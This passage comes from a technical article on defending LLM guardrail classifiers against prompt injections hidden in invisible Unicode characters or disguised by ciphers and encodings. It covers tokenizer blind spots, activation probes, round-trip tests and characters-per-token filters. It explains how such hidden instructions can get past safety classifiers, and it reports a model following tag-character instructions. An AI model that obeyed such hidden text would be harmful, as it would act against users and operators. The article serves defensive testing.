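Normalisation cut the success of zero-width attacks by two thirds but barely affected other attacks. Sanitisation had no effect on zero-width attacks. NFKC leaves zero-width characters in place, so the improvement must have come from the additional removal step. An operator who copied only the NFKC part of this defence would probably see little benefit.

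Normalisation added about 5 milliseconds (less than 0.5%) to a median response time of 1,005 milliseconds, and sanitisation added 31 milliseconds (3.1%). With both in use, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the fixed ones, both against every defence and with no defence. Combining all the defences reduced the success rate by about 81% for both kinds of attack. The adaptive prompts therefore seem to have been more persuasive in general, rather than better at getting past the cleaning. Guo and Wei leave tests against attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work.

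Of the attacks that still succeeded, 31% used zero-width or lookalike characters inside code samples. Guo and Wei note that normalisation can miss characters that code formatting preserves. A developer may have good reason to leave code unchanged, since cleaning can break it, but a classifier should still receive a cleaned copy.

### Whether to clean the training data

An operator who adds a cleaned view also has to decide whether to train the classifier on cleaned text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* tested all four combinations of these two choices for its detector of AI-generated text. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts it detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

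| Training text | Raw live text | Cleaned live text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Cleaning the live text improved detection whether or not the training text had been cleaned, but cleaning the training text reduced detection on both raw and cleaned live text. Many training examples were copies of the same text with different alterations. Cleaning made some of these copies identical, and the software discarded the duplicates, which removed 35.4% of the examples in one sample.

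Cleaning live text helped with only two of the twelve kinds of alteration tested, lookalike letters and zero-width spaces. For a classifier trained on raw text, cleaning raised detection from 85.78% for lookalikes and 73.80% for zero-width spaces to 96.98% for both. Cleaning did not change the results on two other collections of English text, which had no Unicode alterations. This suggests that adding a cleaned version of the text should rarely change a classifier's score for ordinary English.

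The evidence against cleaning the training data is weaker. When the live text was clean, models trained on raw text did better than those trained on cleaned text by only 2.05 percentage points, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds varied by 10.68 points. The models trained on cleaned text also had fewer training examples, which could explain part of the gap.

The zero-width characters in this test were only noise, as in TokSuite. A guardrail must also handle invisible characters that carry a message, so it would still need the decoded view.

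### Sharing the protected model's tokenizer

A classifier that uses the protected model's tokenizer avoids the mismatch without any decoding. Two texts that produce different tokens for the model also produce different tokens for the classifier, as long as both systems receive the same text and neither truncates it.

Alibaba's Qwen team offers such a classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream. It takes token numbers instead of text and labels each token of a reply as the protected model produces it. The team recommends it mainly for models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. For any other model, the operator has to tokenize the text again, which can bring the mismatch back.

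A classifier that shares the model's tokenizer may still be unable to read hidden text. Alibaba's large Qwen3-235B followed instructions written in tag characters in every trial by Aiersilan and colleagues. Qwen3Guard's three sizes have only 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a smaller model may be unable to work out what the same byte tokens spell. Qwen3Guard's developers could add training examples of hidden text, which would be useful because the tokens preserve the letters.

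Requiring the classifier to share the protected model's tokenizer also limits the choice of classifier. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard model has about twice as many parameters as the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 model. An operator who replaces the protected model with one that uses a different tokenizer may also need a new classifier.

### Reading the protected model's activations

A classifier can avoid having a tokenizer at all by using the protected model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind computes

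p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe works from the tokens that the protected model actually received, so it can't miss a character because of a different tokenizer.

Probes also add very little computation, because the protected model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a more elaborate classifier of this type that adds 35 million parameters to the protected model, compared with several billion for a separate guard.

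Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a two-stage system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system combined both scores to make the final decision. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness.

The errors of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe and the classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. The tests covered requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not show how well a probe detects instructions in invisible characters.

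Google has also deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. They tested prompts that contained a request for help with a cyberattack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The way a probe combined its scores for individual tokens made an enormous difference:

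| How the probe combined scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest score for any token, summed over 20 sub-scores | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first two results match the pattern of the arithmetic for multiple views. Averaging hides a strong signal in one place, while taking the highest of many scores raises the chance of a false alarm. The third probe avoids both problems by requiring several neighbouring tokens to look suspicious. In hidden text, ten byte tokens cover only two and a half tag characters, although each token's activations also contain information about earlier tokens.

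Even the third probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

To use a probe, an operator needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API normally doesn't have. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents text, so an operator may have to test or retrain it after every update.

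A probe needs little extra compute only when it scores text that the protected model processes anyway. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that scoring any other text takes an extra pass through the model. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that probes lose their compute advantage when a second, larger model has to process the text to produce the activations. A probe could therefore check the cleaned view with almost no extra compute while the model processes it. Using the probe on the raw, normalised and decoded views could take up to three more passes through a large model, so a small separate classifier would usually be a better choice for those.

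A probe may also miss hidden text that the model has not yet decoded. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, models that complied using a code tool usually ran a program to decode the characters. The activations for the original message may then contain little information about the hidden words, because those words appear only when the program returns its result. The probe therefore has to keep running while the model uses tools and writes its reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks that split a request into scattered fragments often became detectable once the model began to reassemble them.

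## Testing a tokenizer for lost characters

An operator may need extra views, a separate check or a different classifier, depending on which characters the current classifier's tokenizer loses. The operator can find these characters by turning tokens back into text, comparing the classifier's tokens with the protected model's, and watching for unusual token counts. These tests don't require harmful prompts, because a tokenizer that loses a hidden "hello" would lose a hidden attack in the same way.

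### Round trips

A round trip converts a text to tokens and then converts the tokens back to text. If T is the classifier's preprocessing, as before, and D is the decoder, a raw text x comes back as

x̂ = D(T(x)).

Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, describes an open-source suite of tokenizer tests with two measures of how well a text survives this. Exact match is the share of texts that come back unchanged. The character error rate shows how much a text has changed:

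character error rate = L(x, x̂) ÷ |x|.

Here |x| is the number of characters in the raw text, and L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one text into the other.

If two different texts are both unchanged after encoding and decoding, their tokens must differ, because identical tokens would decode to identical text. A failed round trip doesn't prove that encoding lost characters. The decoder may have added or dropped a space, for example, which wouldn't affect a classifier because it never uses the decoder. After a failure, the team should therefore check the tokens.

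If a tokenizer deletes the five tag characters in the doctored line and changes nothing else, the character error rate is 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21. The rate is the same if it replaces them with a placeholder that decodes to five other characters, but a test that only compares lengths, like the one in the Sindhi study, would not detect the replacement.

According to Meister, frequent exact-match failures with a character error rate near zero suggest small systematic changes such as normalisation, while a high rate suggests a fundamental problem. This is a reasonable guide for choosing a tokenizer for a new language model, but it could mislead a guardrail team. A web page of 5,000 characters that loses a hidden instruction of 50 characters has an error rate of only 0.01. If 999 other pages come back intact, the average rate across all 1,000 is 0.00001. The team should list every lost character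 by type instead of relying on averages.

The suite runs on texts the user supplies. Ordinary text contains few tag characters, so the team has to add its own test strings. The team can also register a new tokenizer class to test the classifier's cleaning code and tokenizer together.

### Comparing with the raw text

A round trip's result depends on which version of the text the team compares with the decoded tokens. The next table uses Hugging Face's BERT normaliser with its default settings and assumes that the vocabulary includes the smiling face. Under these conditions, both lines decode to "have a lovely day 🙂".

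| Version compared with the decoded text | Error rate, clean line | Error rate, doctored line |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 1 ÷ 19 = 0.05 | 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 |
| Raw text in lower case | 0 | 5 ÷ 24 = 0.21 |
| Text after BERT's normaliser | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the doctored line gets a perfect score because the normaliser deleted the hidden word from both sides of the comparison. SentencePiece's lossless tokenization has the same limitation.

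Comparing the output with the raw text reveals the loss, but every sentence with a capital letter also fails. The comparison in the middle row avoids this by ignoring only a change the team has decided is harmless. Comparing the output with both the raw and the normalised text also helps to locate a fault. If only the raw comparison fails, the normaliser caused the change. If both fail, at least some of the change happened after normalisation.

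Meister found that three byte-level tokenizers in her own experiments, all trained on English text, lacked 32 of the 256 possible byte values. The training software had included only the bytes that occurred in its sample. The tokenizers deleted the missing bytes without an error message. These included the opening curly brace and the carriage return, which marks line endings in some files.

The deletion made one of the resulting models look better because it never had to predict the deleted characters. It scored 0.371 bits per byte on predicting code, where lower is better, compared with 0.399 for the same design with all 256 bytes. A classifier's accuracy could mislead its developers in the same way if the tokenizer deletes the difficult part of each test message.

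Valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a team can check for this fault by confirming that the vocabulary contains all 243. If the byte F3 were missing, every tag character would lose its first byte.

### Comparing the two tokenizers

A round trip tests only one tokenizer, so the team also has to compare the classifier's with the protected model's. Let T₁ be the classifier's preprocessing and T₂ the protected model's. A pair of texts x and y exposes a blind spot if

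T₁(x) = T₁(y) and T₂(x) ≠ T₂(y).

To look for blind spots, the team runs the same harmless strings through both systems and lists the pairs that the protected model's tokenizer encodes differently but the classifier's encodes identically. The example below applies the rules described earlier to a classifier that uses Hugging Face's BERT normaliser with default settings and a protected model that uses byte-level BPE with all 256 bytes and no normaliser.

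| Pair of test strings | Classifier's tokens | Protected model's tokens | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" and "hello" | Same | Different | Acceptable loss |
| "hello" with and without a joiner inside | Same | Different | Blind spot |
| A heart with and without U+FE0F | Same | Different | Blind spot |
| Clean line and hidden "hello" | Same | Different | Blind spot |
| Hidden "hello" and hidden "peace" | Same | Different | Blind spot |
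| "hello" with a Latin and a Cyrillic "e" | Different | Different | No loss, but the classifier may not recognise the word |

Each type of invisible character needs its own test string. With accent stripping off, only the variation selector would survive, so a team that tested only the heart might wrongly conclude that the tokenizer keeps all invisible characters.

Companies that offer a model through an API may not reveal its tokens, but some let customers count them. Meister used these counts to work out approximately how Claude's tokenizer splits text. She counted the tokens in pieces of text repeated several times and, separately, compared the count for a joined text with the total for its parts. She accepted a splitting rule only when both methods agreed and the result held for several Claude models.

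A team could test hidden text in a similar way by adding 5, 10 and then 20 tag characters to a line. If the API keeps them as bytes, 20 characters should add about 80 tokens, or 40 if the vocabulary has an entry for their three shared bytes. If the count hardly changes, something has probably deleted or merged the characters. The counting service might not apply the same filters as the model itself, so the team should confirm the result with the harmless line in the real application.

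### Characters per token

Unusual token counts can also reveal disguised text in live messages. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a filter based on

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens.

Byte-pair encoding splits unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so disguised text usually has fewer characters per token. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer used 128 tokens for 613 characters of English, an average of 4.79 characters per token. After a cipher shifted each letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, an average of 2.09.

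Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each in five ways: with the letter-shifting cipher, in reverse, in Base64, as binary digits, and with numbers in place of some letters. This gave about 120,000 texts. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the ordinary prompts from the disguised ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Estimated false alarms |
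|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is an estimate from their separate results for each disguise. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five disguises. The same ordinary prompts made up half the texts in each comparison, so the 0.4% of errors were probably false alarms on about 0.8% of those prompts. At that rate, a service with 100,000 ordinary messages a day would have about 800 false alarms a day. They appear to have measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to choose the thresholds, but this probably matters little when there is only one number to fit.

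None of the five disguises uses invisible characters. The next table shows the expected effect of the hidden "hello" if the visible line takes five tokens.

| Text and tokenizer | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean line | 19 | 5 | 3.80 |
| Doctored line, one token per hidden byte | 24 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Doctored line, shared bytes joined | 24 | 15 | 1.60 |
| Doctored line, hidden word merged into one unknown token | 24 | 6 | 4.00 |
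| Doctored line, hidden word deleted | 24 | 5 | 4.80 |

The filter would catch the doctored line if the tokenizer split the hidden word into bytes. If the tokenizer merged or deleted the word, the average would rise and the line would look more like ordinary English. A team whose classifier has a lossy tokenizer should therefore calculate the average with the protected model's tokenizer or another byte-level one.

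A very high average number of characters per token could reveal a long deletion. With 100 deleted letters, the line would have 119 characters and still only five tokens, an average of 23.8. But long runs of spaces can also raise the average if the tokenizer discards them. Counting the invisible characters in the raw text is simpler and more reliable.

Hidden text can also be harder to detect in a long message. Suppose an email has 2,000 characters and 450 tokens. Adding a hidden "hello" of 20 tokens lowers the average only from 4.44 to 4.27 characters per token, still well above every threshold. For mixed text, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the threshold to a small window that moves through the tokens. They illustrate this with a window of five tokens but report no error rates for it. Such a short window would often flag ordinary text, such as a phone number or an emoji.

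### Ordinary text with low averages

Chinese and Arabic have low averages even when nobody has disguised anything, and Zychlinski and Kainan found that their filter could not separate these languages reliably from disguised English. They add a second measure, for which GPT-2's older tokenizer encodes the text, the software decodes each token separately, and the lengths are added up:

total length of the separately decoded tokens ÷ length of the text.

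The ratio is 1 for ordinary or disguised text in Latin letters. It is higher for Chinese, because GPT-2 splits a character into fragments and each fragment decodes to at least one symbol. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so its ratio is at least 2.

An operator might use this ratio to exempt Chinese and Arabic from the filter, but hidden tag characters also raise it. If GPT-2 used one token for each byte of the emoji and the tag characters, the ratio for the doctored line would be 42 ÷ 24 = 1.75. The exemption would then let through the line that the first measure caught. Basing the exemption on which scripts the message contains would be safer.

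Languages with poor vocabulary coverage have especially low averages. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers across 15 languages on six measures, including characters per token, and found stark disparities. Better coverage doesn't always bring the average up to the thresholds for English. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) adapts GPT-4o's tokenizer for Indian languages, English and code. It encodes a 37-character Odia sentence in 21 tokens, or 1.76 characters per token, while Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer needs 99 tokens, or 0.37 characters per token. Both averages are far below the English thresholds.

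Code can fall below them too. On a set of short Python problems, Shravan's figures work out to 3.13 characters per token for the new tokenizer and 2.36 for Sarvam-1, another tokenizer for Indian languages. So can numbers. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "1234567890" into four tokens, an average of 2.5 characters per token.

Emoji can score the same as hidden text on this measure. A tokenizer that uses one token per byte turns the 7 code points of the England flag emoji into 28 tokens, an average of 0.25 code points per token. A run of hidden tag characters has the same average.

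A low average number of characters per token is a better reason to inspect a message than to block it. The team should set separate thresholds for each script and for code, and leave valid emoji out of the calculation. Checking code points directly is more precise for known invisible characters, while characters per token is more useful for disguises that nobody has written a rule for.

### Deciding who handles invisible characters

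A tokenizer can pass thorough tests and still leave an application exposed. Shravan ran 23 tests on the new tokenizer, and it passed them all. In the round-trip test, all 1,000 sentences came back unchanged, including some with emoji and mixed scripts. This suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% for similar sentences, but it is little evidence about characters missing from the sample.

Another test used 13 awkward inputs, including null bytes, a sequence of 100 emoji and a text with 50 zero-width spaces. The tokenizer processed them all without producing an unknown token.

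A third test placed zero-width spaces and right-to-left overrides, which reverse the display order of text, near the markers that separate parts of a chat. The tokenizer neither detected nor removed them. Shravan considers this the application's problem and still counts the result as a pass, because every byte-level tokenizer in the comparison behaved the same way.

That division of work is sensible because deleting hidden characters in the tokenizer would destroy evidence. But the application's developer may assume the guardrail handles these characters, while the guardrail's supplier may have tested only visible attacks.

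The audit also found 18 vocabulary entries, inherited from GPT-4o's tokenizer, that contain zero-width or text-direction characters. Shravan kept them because they occurred in the test corpus and removing them might have disrupted other tokens. The entries show that such characters are common enough in training text to be included in the vocabulary, so they are likely to appear in ordinary messages as well as attacks.

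An operator should record what should happen to each type of invisible character and which person or team is responsible for it. For instance, the preprocessing layer might decode misplaced tag characters, while the security team reviews runs of variation selectors. Whoever maintains the application should repeat the parity test after any change to the classifier, the protected model or the tokenizer library.

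They should also send the doctored line through the whole application. If the preprocessing layer works, the log will contain five misplaced tag characters, one of the classifier's views will contain "hello" in ordinary letters, and the protected model will receive only the cleaned line.
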